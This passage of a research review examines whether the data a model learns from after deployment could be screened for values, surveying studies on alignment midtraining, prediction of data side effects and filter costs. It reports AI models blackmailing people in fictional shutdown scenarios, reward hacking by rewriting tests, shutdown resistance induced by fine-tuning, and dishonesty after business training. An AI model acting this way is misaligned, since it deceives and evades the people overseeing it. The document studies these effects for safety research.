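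All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the differences between them but did not remove them. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 34 per cent for the unfiltered model and 9 per cent for the one with good examples. The model trained on bad examples throughout ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 27 per cent against 35. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

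The study has limits that matter for a screen. The synthetic documents closely matched the test scenarios, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be the main reason they worked. A broader set of public-domain novels, rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, had a much weaker effect, even though it contained more tokens than the synthetic documents used at the same stage. Good examples also left general personality traits such as agreeableness almost unchanged. The models answered multiple-choice questions and were too weak to carry out long tasks, so the study shows what they predict an AI would choose, not what they would do with real tools.

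### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of these limits with the same synthetic documents. Researchers took a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its initial training on general text. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI, while a third copy skipped this step. All three then had reasoning post-training on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

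The three copies finished in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three scored much better. The order did not hold in tests that looked less like the documents. Across seven sets of chat tests, the two copies trained on documents about AI mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on none. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, while the copy trained on good examples did better in a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. In tests of agents, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

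This weakens the case for treating every description of AI misconduct as dangerous. In a more capable model, the documents clearly affected answers only on questions that closely resembled them, and later reinforcement learning influenced behaviour elsewhere more than the documents did. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, news about AI incidents might be useful. But the post covers only one kind of document and one amount of text, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary.

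### Descriptions of the model itself

Anthropic's experiments mostly use documents about its own model, Claude, or about the rules a model should follow. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of description alone. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task intended, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. The researchers generated one set of documents that described Claude as often doing this and another that described it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour.

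In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after training on the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the second. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Realistic post-training removed almost all of the most harmful effects, such as overwriting tests, but small increases in subtler reward hacking remained. Like OpenAI, Hu and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and they name the large volume of text as a key limitation.

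Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found lasting effects in *Teaching Claude Why*, which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios where the model was about to be shut down. They concluded that the model's safety training, mostly ordinary chat, had not covered situations in which it acts through tools, so it fell back on what its earlier training text had led it to expect of an AI. They suspect that many of these expectations came from science fiction, though they did not trace the behaviour to particular texts. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

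Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants the model to have, and on stories about admirable AI that did not involve blackmail. The improvement from the constitution documents persisted after reinforcement learning, unlike most of the effects in OpenAI's test. The two results are compatible, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's targeted reasoning and included no safety training. Anthropic's documents also explained the reasons for good behaviour and described the model's own future character, while OpenAI's described fictional AI systems.

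AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* takes the sceptical view that initial training has little influence on alignment and post-training matters much more. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a film villain. Kutasov and colleagues accept much of this in their explanation, in which expectations from earlier text take over where post-training has left a gap. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many such gaps a model in general use will encounter.

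Descriptions can also change what a model learns from other, apparently harmless material. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same tastes in cheese. One set attributed the tastes to a preference for affordable things, the other to a preference for American ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. They also found that documents explaining a set of rules, combined with example conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions by agents from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone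 reduced the rate nearly as much.

A screen for persona should catch documents that describe the model's own values, but it would have no grounds to stop the chats about cheese. A screen that scored each item separately also could not account for how the documents and chats affect one another.

### Filtering compared with adding good examples

In Tice and colleagues' study, filtering out text about AI lowered the model's misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent, while adding good examples lowered it to 9 per cent. Doing both lowered it to 4 per cent, but after post-training the combination was no better than good examples alone (16 per cent against 13). Filtering also meant losing more data, since the blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course but mentioned conflict between intelligent species.

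The results probably differ because a model trained without text about AI has little basis for predicting what an AI would do under pressure. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, so filtering them out removes information about both the temptation and the right response.

However, good examples didn't make a model resistant to later harmful training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four main models on subtly bad advice about medicine, finance and sport, and each became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started at 9 per cent. Adding good examples also doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep a deployed model's values fixed, because it changes those values on purpose. A screen for normative wording would admit the good examples as readily as the bad ones.

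### Daily news about AI incidents

None of these experiments trained a deployed model on a small daily batch of real news. The results on models before release consistently show that concentrated descriptions of AI behaviour can shift a model's choices in similar situations. How far this extends to later updates depends on the amount of text, when the model sees it in training and what else the model learns.

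A deployed model may take in enough reports about AI to change its behaviour. If it trained on 200 reports a day, at 1,000 tokens each, it would take in 73 million tokens a year. That is more than the 59 million that produced most of the effect Hu and colleagues found, although their documents all repeated the same claims about one model. Real news would be more varied, and it would be more diluted if the model also learned from other kinds of material. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of synthetic bad examples at the end of training, which made up half of the final billion tokens. At 200 reports a day, the deployed model would take almost seven years to reach that amount.

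The timing of the documents gives more reason for concern. Bad examples raised the misalignment rate to 51 per cent when Tice and colleagues spread them through training, and to 74 per cent when they added about a tenth as much at the end. In most of these studies, post-training came after the documents and removed part of their effect. A deployed model learns from new documents after its safety training, so safety training no longer comes last unless the developer repeats it. But Tice and colleagues measured the 74 per cent rate in a base model, which had no assistant training to resist the change, so it doesn't predict the rate in a deployed model.

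In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used a training order closer to that of deployment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that already had assistant training, on about 3,000 generated documents, many in the style of institutional reports. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions take into account, and claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful and harmless naturally develop empathy for other species. They never told the reader to care about animals. The model then scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion towards animals, against 40 per cent for a copy trained on questions and answers with similar content. The documents had an advantage because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens, but the result suggests that a few million tokens of description can matter even after assistant training.

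The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated fine-tuning. Ordinary updates might remove the effect of a burst of AI news, though not of a steady supply. It is less clear whether ordinary updates also revive expectations from before release. An early forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards their earlier misalignment rates. The current paper reports no such return in a test with about 729 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises.

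A developer worried about this would have to treat text about AI behaviour as a separate category, because it lacks the usual signs of value-laden text. Like a support desk's conversations, it would probably overrepresent failures, since an agent that deletes a company's database is more newsworthy than one that follows its instructions all year.

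## Can a screen predict what training on the data will do?

A screen can predict only some of the effects of training on a dataset. Existing methods mostly work on whole datasets, and they often misjudge how large an effect will be.

Finding an effect label requires training a copy of the model. In one set of tests on mid-sized open models, this took between 28 minutes and two hours per dataset on a single graphics processor. Reading the material for values takes much less computing, but the effect may be hard to predict from the wording, as with the neutral passages about animals and the ordinary chats about cheese described earlier. Models can even pick up traits from data that has no visible link to those traits.

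Two methods from 2026 are meant to estimate the effect of training on the data without doing the training. Both use a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

### Adding a dataset's average to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training by pushing a model's hidden states towards those that the training data produces. Their method has four steps:

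1. Run each training example through the original model and record the hidden state at the last token, at every layer. By that token the model has processed the whole example.
2. Average these hidden states over all the examples. The result is one list of numbers per layer, a kind of signature for the dataset.
3. Ask the original model a test question. While it answers, add the signature to its hidden states at every layer, multiplied by a scaling coefficient.
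4. Repeat this for many questions and count how often the answers show the behaviour of interest.

In symbols, with h₁ to hₙ for the hidden states of the n examples, a for a hidden state during the test and α for the scaling coefficient:

signature h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) ÷ n

adjusted state = a + α × h

If a hidden state had only two numbers, and two examples gave (2, 4) and (4, 0), the signature would be their average, (3, 2). Adding it with a coefficient of 2 would change a test state of (1, 1) to (7, 5). The weights never change, so the developer can remove the effect by leaving out the addition.

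Wang and colleagues think this works because hidden states reflect statistical patterns in a text as well as its meaning. They tested the idea on examples that never mentioned New York City but had made models favour it. The hidden states pointed towards the city's name more strongly than they did for ordinary data, but only further into each example, not at the start.

The main test used four datasets that looked harmless but made models favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. The researchers measured how often the model named the target when they asked for its favourite animal, place or leader. They also trained the model on four datasets of ordinary instructions and code, and counted how often it gave unsafe answers to 200 adversarial prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights.

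| Training data | Behaviour measured | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda set | Names pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City set | Names the city | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Reagan set | Names Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| UK set | Names the UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Instructions, some on safety | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 41.9% | 47.3% |
| Instructions, none on safety | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 44.9% | 52.1% |
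| Secure code | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 47.9% | 45.1% |
| Code with security flaws | Unsafe answers | 40.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |

The method got the direction right in seven of the eight cases. On the four preference datasets, text-based checks using a keyword search and GPT-4o predicted none of the shifts, even though GPT-4o was prompted to be highly sensitive to hidden signals that could carry preferences.

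The predicted sizes are much less reliable. The Reagan estimate implied a mild preference, but the trained model named Reagan almost every time. The method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, would name pandas in 23.2 per cent of answers after training on the panda set, but the actual figure was 63.4 per cent. The safety results are also weaker than they look. All four datasets made the model less safe, so a rule that always predicted a less safe model would have done equally well on direction. The method also predicted that secure code would do less damage than either set of instructions, but it did the most.

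The method's most instructive failure is its prediction for New York City. The dataset's hidden bias probably had little to do with the fall, because training on ordinary data cut the rate even further, to 0.8 per cent. The method did not predict that fall either. This suggests that fine-tuning itself can change a preference more than the content does, as do the animal-welfare experiments, in which neutral passages also shifted the models. A method that works only from the content will tend to miss such changes.

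The prediction also depends on the choice of scaling coefficient. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the one from the largest value at which the model still wrote coherent text. For instructions without safety topics, a coefficient of 1 gave a predicted rate of 46.9 per cent, close to the true 44.9. A coefficient of 2 gave 52.1, and at 3 the output broke down and the rate dropped to 1.1. Someone who doesn't yet know the true rate has no good way to choose between 1 and 2. Looking for the strongest expression of a trait is also a poor way to predict that the trait will fade.

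The method is faster than training. On Qwen3-14B it took about 450 seconds, compared with 2,519 for training on the panda set and 1,708 for the New York set. On Google's Gemma-3-12b-it, it took about a tenth of the training time. It also needs few examples. Four examples from the Reagan set were enough to predict a rise, from 9.4 to 15.6 per cent, whereas the training run used 8,747. Four were enough partly because every example in the set came from the same biased source. Wang and colleagues accept that a mixture of biased and normal examples would be harder, and they leave that case to future work, along with finding the individual examples responsible.

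Like other tests of effects, the method would have missed the shift towards Reagan if nobody had thought to ask about the model's favourite leader.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

A method from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, can suggest which behaviours to ask about. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) works with preference data, in which each item has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Developers want the model to learn some of the differences between the two answers, such as accuracy. The preferred answers may also differ in unintended ways, such as using more bold type or agreeing more with the user, and the model can learn those differences too.

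To find them, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as an apology or a reference to scripture. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the sparse autoencoder over every preferred and rejected answer, and group features that tend to be active together. One group might correspond to refusals.
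2. Group the pairs of answers by subject, ignoring which answer in each pair was the preferred one.
3. Score each pair on each group of features. A feature counts +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score is the average over the group.
4. For each subject, subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score of the pairs on that subject.
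5. Split the data in half, repeat the calculation on each half, and drop any result whose sign differs between the halves. Rank the rest by size and show them to a person, with examples.

In an invented example, the refusal group has four features. In one pair about medication, three of them are active only in the rejected answer and one only in the preferred answer, so the pair scores (1 − 3) ÷ 4 = −0.5. If pairs about medication average −0.30 and all others average +0.05, the difference is −0.35, and the screen predicts that training will make the model refuse less often when people ask about medication. Step 4 subtracts the average of the other pairs because preferred answers may be longer overall, which would make many features look preferred on every subject.

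The researchers also run the analysis in reverse, grouping prompts and finding which features of the answers shift for each group. This distinguishes data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

They tested both versions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset from the research institute Ai2. They predicted the changes in features before training, then compared these predictions with the real changes between the model's answers before and after training. R², the share of variation in the real changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the version that starts from features of the answers and 0.58 for the version that starts from groups of prompts. Many prompt groups make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, which is often too little to change the model noticeably.

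An R² of 0.9 is far higher than anything in Wang and colleagues' results, but the prediction was easier because the comparison prompts came from Dolci itself. The figure measures how well the method predicts changes on requests like those in the training data, whereas side effects, by definition, appear on other kinds of requests. There is also some evidence about side effects. The analysis showed that parts of Dolci reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests on separate safety benchmarks.

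The method also found behaviours that nobody would have listed in advance. Training made the model more likely to flatter people who asked speculative physics questions and to add links, nearly all invented, to answers on sensitive subjects. Ai2 (2026) describes a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Training made the model more willing to write these stories.

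The researchers filtered out dubious fan fiction by searching for telltale patterns, but the trained model still showed some tendency to write it. They traced this partly to an earlier stage of training, which included many more similar stories, and suspect that related examples in the remaining data strengthened the tendency. The behaviour could therefore grow even if a screen correctly identified and blocked the offending items.

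For a deployed model, the method seems most promising for screening user ratings, like those OpenAI partly blames for GPT-4o's sycophancy, because it looks for patterns across many items. A thumbs-up usually applies to one answer, not to a pair, so a developer would have to compare liked answers with disliked ones on similar subjects. News and reference documents have no rejected version to compare against. Bhalla and colleagues built a variant for unpaired data and used it to find the fan-fiction examples described earlier, but the R² figures apply to preference pairs.

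The prediction requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, one pass over all the answers, and someone to read the ranked list, but no trial training run. That person must also judge which of the predicted changes are bad, because the calculation does not cover this.

### Asking a reader to predict the effect

A simpler method would be to show the data to a capable reader and ask what training on it would do. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people and models can answer that question. Their collection contains 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 prompts and answers, and many read like ordinary training material. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on any one of them makes it show one of eight behaviours more often. The behaviours include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed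 and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions with no connection to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Earlier surprising findings partly inspired the eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues cite, for example, the finding in "Weird generalization and inductive backdoors" that outdated bird names can induce a nineteenth-century persona.

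Twenty-five machine-learning researchers took part in the study, and 21 passed an attention check. Each was given eight datasets from a sample of 64 and predicted which of the eight listed behaviours training on each one would induce. They saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest. Many datasets induced several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues accepted any of these as correct, and a random guess would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of 168 trials. If only the intended behaviour counted, they were right in 21 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

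A frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better on the same datasets and was right in 86 per cent of trials. Much of this accuracy came from one answer, resistance to shutdown, which 67 per cent of the datasets induced. The model named the intended behaviour in 57 per cent of trials and usually chose resistance to shutdown in the rest. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67 per cent, which is better than the human researchers did. Ye and colleagues believe the behaviour is so common because fine-tuning makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown that it used to meet with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, many of these results reflect the loss of a standard refusal more than a new attitude to being switched off.

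Three versions of GPT-5.6 also audited the whole collection. Each read every dataset and picked one of the eight behaviours. All three missed the intended behaviour on 20 per cent of the datasets. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted a harder version, with four guesses per dataset but no list to choose from, and none of its guesses matched on 19 per cent. These failure rates are slightly too high, because an auditor was also marked wrong if it named a different behaviour that the dataset did induce.

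The larger gap in the evidence for a screen is that the study doesn't measure how often a model would raise false alarms. Every dataset in the study had a side effect, and in the multiple-choice task the auditors knew this and chose from a list of eight. In deployment, most batches would be harmless and there would be no list. A model that does well on the multiple-choice task might also predict side effects for batches that have none.

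Other features of the study make the problem look worse than it usually is. Ye and colleagues built the collection out of datasets with unexpected effects, so the share that auditors miss is a poor guide to how often ordinary material surprises anyone. The effects were often small in absolute terms, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same dataset again. All the datasets are synthetic, and the tests covered only single replies, not long conversations or work with tools.

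The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five other open models, with between one and 14 billion weights, on every dataset. In 72 per cent of cases the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. This could help a developer test material on a small, cheap model before training an expensive one. But effects that no auditor had predicted, which most need such a test, appeared in all five models only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for effects that every auditor had predicted. Even the largest of the five models is far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

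Ye and colleagues hope that others will use the collection to train better predictors. They cite "Persona vectors" as an example of adapting interpretability methods for this purpose, and *Alignment forecasting*, a September 2026 post by Chen, Lee and colleagues, as an example of training a specialised model to predict misalignment from data.

### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

Training meant to teach a skill has already had a side effect of this kind in a commercial model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, received training focused on business skills and on holding its own against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

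The evidence comes partly from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and manages stock, and its score is the final bank balance. Anthropic ran both models at two settings for how much effort they put into reasoning:

| Model | Final balance, high effort | Final balance, maximum effort |
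|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear instances in Opus 4.8 of the concerning conduct that earlier models had shown in the simulation. But Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and struck worse deals, which Anthropic says is why it earned less. Anthropic is now working on training that would restore the business ability without the dishonesty.

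The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the business training alone contributed. Anthropic bases its attribution on its own investigation of how particular kinds of training affect its models. Even so, the case bears on the proposal to let facts and skills through and hold values back. Negotiating with suppliers is a skill, and practice at it would pass a screen for opinions, norms or persona. But an agent can gain in a negotiation by hiding a weakness or bluffing about a rival offer, and training rewards whatever works, as with the salespeople who get better at manipulating others.

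The case also shows that removing such material can remove protective training. Along with the rest, the developer dropped the part that taught Opus 4.7 to resist adversarial agents. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an agent, though this may have a different cause.

Neither Wang and colleagues' method nor Goodfire's obviously fits this kind of training, in which a model learns from the outcome of its own actions, because the training text doesn't exist until the model has acted. A developer could compare records of successful and failed negotiations, and might notice that the successful ones contain more bluffing.

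### A stream of small updates

All these studies test one dataset at a time, while a model that learns in deployment would train on a series of small batches. A single batch may change the model too little to measure, but the changes can add up.

Suppose a model gives a misleading answer 5 per cent of the time, and each daily update raises the rate by 0.1 percentage points. A developer would need about 750,000 answers from each version to detect one day's change reliably.[^] After 100 days the rate would be 15 per cent, and about 140 answers each from the original and current versions would be enough to detect the difference. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, every update passes and the model ends up giving misleading answers three times as often. The developer therefore has to compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the version that last went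 through full safety testing.

Prediction could follow the same rule. With Wang and colleagues' method, a developer could keep a running average of the hidden states for everything admitted since the reference version and update it with each new batch, which would take almost no storage. However, the average doesn't reflect how much material was admitted, so the method can show which way a stream is pushing the model but not how far the model has moved. For the Reagan set, with a coefficient of 1, the predicted rate stayed between 15.4 and 18.8 per cent whether the researchers used four examples or 256, yet training on all 8,747 produced a rate of 98.4 per cent.

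Averaging also works badly on mixed material. If one item in 100 carries a trait, 99 per cent of the items averaged into the batch's signature are ordinary. Goodfire's method works better because it looks for differences within each subject, but it needs enough items on that subject. In a daily batch of 10,000, a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data has ten items. A developer would probably have to pool several weeks of material to get a stable result, and by then the model would already have trained on most of it.

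Every update also changes the model that the prediction was made for. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the January weights may describe the June weights poorly, and a batch that would have had no effect in January may have one in June. The cheese experiments showed an interaction of this kind, which a separate prediction for each batch would miss.

Frequent checks would also produce false alarms. If a developer tested for 20 behaviours every day, with a test that wrongly flags a change 5 per cent of the time, it would get one false alarm a day on average. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms, but it would detect only larger changes unless the developer collected more answers.

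These difficulties make prediction unconvincing as a gate on each small update. Wang and colleagues' method is also less useful for these updates because its main attraction is that it avoids a training run, and a model that learns in deployment will train on the admitted material anyway. The developer can train a copy first, test it against the reference version, and deploy it only if it passes. Prediction would save only the training runs that end in rejection, and those will be few if most batches are harmless.

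Prediction could be more useful for deciding what to test. If OpenAI had run Goodfire's kind of analysis on its user ratings in April 2025, a preference for agreement might have appeared near the top of the list before release, provided it was common enough in the ratings to stand out.

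## How much useful knowledge would a screen block?

In worked examples with plausible error rates, a screen that judged short items one at a time could block a fifth of the facts offered to a deployed model, and a screen that discarded whole documents could block most of them. No published study appears to report the loss for a screen of this kind. Experiments with filters on pretraining text show how such losses can affect a model, but those filters looked for hazardous biology or abusive language, not values.

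### Ten thousand items

Suppose a deployed model collects 10,000 update candidates, 3,000 value-laden and 7,000 factual, and the screen has a recall of 80 per cent and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. These numbers are all assumptions.

| | Value-laden | Factual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 2,400 | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| Admitted | 600 | 5,600 | 6,200 |

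The screen blocks 1,400 facts, more than a third of everything it blocks, and admits 600 value-laden items. The developer gives up a fifth of the facts to cut the value-laden share of the training material from 30 per cent to 9.7 per cent.

No method in the English CheckThat! experiments described earlier reached the assumed recall. The assumed 30 per cent share of subjective sentences is close to the share in that competition's English test set, but those sentences came from articles on controversial topics. The share would be far lower in product manuals and far higher in customer complaints.

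When value-laden items are rare, as in the first section's example, a stream needs screening less, but the screen blocks more facts for each value-laden item it catches. If only 1,000 of these 10,000 items are value-laden, the screen blocks 2.25 facts for each one it catches. If 5,000 are, it blocks one fact for every four it catches.

An average rate can also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 5,000 of the 7,000 facts are technical and the screen wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, while the other 2,000 concern law, medicine and current affairs and it wrongly flags 57.5 per cent of those. The screen still blocks 250 + 1,150 = 1,400 facts, or 20 per cent, but the model misses more than half of the facts about law, medicine and current affairs.

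### When one sentence removes a document

The loss grows quickly if the screen judges sentences but discards documents. Suppose each of the 7,000 factual items is a document of ten sentences, and the screen drops the whole document whenever it flags one sentence. If errors on different sentences are independent, the chance that a purely factual document survives is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The screen therefore blocks about 89 per cent of the factual documents, or roughly 6,250 of the 7,000. With a false-positive rate of 6 per cent per sentence, about the same as the five-model vote in the CheckThat! experiments, it would still block 46 per cent. Blocking only 5 per cent would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent per sentence.

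Errors are rarely independent. A classifier that misreads a term such as "non-compliant" will probably misread it each time it appears in the same medical report, so its mistakes will cluster in some documents. If they clustered completely, the screen would lose only 20 per cent of the documents. The real figure would probably lie between 20 and 89 per cent, and a developer would have to count the lost documents to find it.

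The classifier used in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) splits a long document into chunks and discards the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. It can read 8,192 tokens at once, so a document has far fewer chances of a false alarm than it would under a sentence-by-sentence screen.

Any such rule is more likely to remove longer documents, so the share of documents removed can understate the share of text removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern with a classifier for toxic language. In two large text collections, the documents the classifier rated highly toxic were 2.5 and 3.5 times as long as the others.

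A screen could instead drop only the flagged sentences. At the same rates, each factual document would lose two of its ten sentences on average, and only 11 per cent of documents would remain complete. A missing sentence can make the rest misleading. Suppose a leaflet reads: "The usual dose is 3 g a day. Patients with kidney disease should take half." A filter for normative claims would keep the first sentence and drop the second, so the model would learn the dose without the exception for kidney disease.

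### The subjects that would lose most

In some subjects, facts usually take the form of rules, recommendations or judgements. The table gives an invented update candidate for each of six such subjects.

| Subject | Update candidate | Why a screen might flag it | Likely result of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | "Landlords must now return deposits within 14 days." | It states a duty. | The model quotes the old deadline. |
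| Clinical guidelines | "Doctors should no longer prescribe this drug in pregnancy." | It recommends an action. | The model describes the drug as suitable. |
| Workplace rules | "Two managers must approve any payment over £5,000." | It gives an order. | The model tells staff that one approval is enough. |
| History | "The inquiry found that guards had treated prisoners cruelly." | "Cruelly" both describes and judges. | The model doesn't know the inquiry's main finding. |
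| News | "The minister resigned after colleagues called her plan reckless." | It repeats an opinion. | The model thinks she is still in office. |
| Users' preferences | "Mr Haddad wants short answers without jokes." | It describes a persona. | The model keeps joking with Mr Haddad. |

A screen can block useful knowledge by mistake or by working as intended. The minister's resignation is a fact, so a classifier that blocks the report because of the word "reckless" has made an error, which counts toward its false-positive rate. The sentence about deposits says what landlords must do, so a screen for normative claims is correct to flag it. A model that advises tenants needs that sentence, but the error rates don't count blocking it as a mistake.

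A better classifier would make this second loss worse, because it would catch more of the new laws. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 value-laden items in the first example are rules and recommendations that the model needs, and the screen catches 800 of them. With the 1,400 wrongly flagged facts, it blocks 2,200 of 8,000 useful items, or 27.5 per cent. A perfect classifier would block none of the facts but all 1,000 rules and recommendations, or 12.5 per cent of the useful items.

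A developer could reduce this loss by changing the definition, for example by exempting statutes and official guidance. The exemption would have to depend on an item's source, because anyone can write "must" and "the policy requires". It would also let through any values expressed in the official material, which may be acceptable for a country's tax rules but less so for a company's guidance on discouraging refund claims.

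The affected subjects are also the ones that change most often. A model learns most of its chemistry before release, and little of it goes out of date in a year, while deadlines, drug warnings and the names of ministers go out of date sooner. A screen that works well on technical text but badly on law and news would therefore fail on much of the material that gives a developer a reason to update the model.

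Users' preferences are the easiest of the six to give up. One person's taste in answers is of little use to anyone else, and a note about it, like the one about Dr Rahman, is safer in external memory than in the weights.

### What earlier filters cost

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that would not know facts useful for making biological weapons, even if an attacker later trained them further. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on sensitive biology. They removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. They trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on the rest and compared it with one trained on everything.

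The filter worked as intended. Accuracy on sensitive biology questions, asked without answer options, fell from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, about the level of random guessing. The average on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.05 to 55.53 per cent. The largest drop was on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent. A version with a more selective filter in the final stage averaged 57.88 per cent, above the unfiltered model, so differences of this size may be largely noise.

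The small loss is surprising because the filter was imprecise. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. In another version, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 checked the flagged documents, and the share removed from pretraining fell from 8.42 to 0.94 per cent. If that classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the documents the word list removed were harmless. Even a two-stage filter that used the classifier with a much stricter threshold removed a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

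General benchmarks could not show the loss of those pages, because they test school and university subjects, common sense and reading. A model with no knowledge of the tournament can still get full marks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

Repetition also protects general knowledge. If five documents state the same fact and a filter has an independent 20 per cent chance of removing each, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If only one document states the fact, the chance of losing it is 20 per cent. Web text repeats the boiling point of water thousands of times, but a change in a shop's refund period may appear in a single message. Deployment material probably contains many more facts that appear only once, so a filter that did little damage before release could do much more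 afterwards. Repetition also gives less protection when the documents share the wording that triggers the filter, as five reports of the same new law probably would.

Hazardous biology is also easier to screen for than values. Its vocabulary is distinctive, and O'Brien and colleagues note that such knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. Words such as "should", "fair" and "safe" appear in every subject, so a values screen with the same recall would probably remove a much larger share of the material.

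O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other research groups had filtered toxic and harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training, some of their models were easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. Values are more like those tendencies than like facts about viruses, so a screen for values could block more useful knowledge than the biology filter and give less protection.

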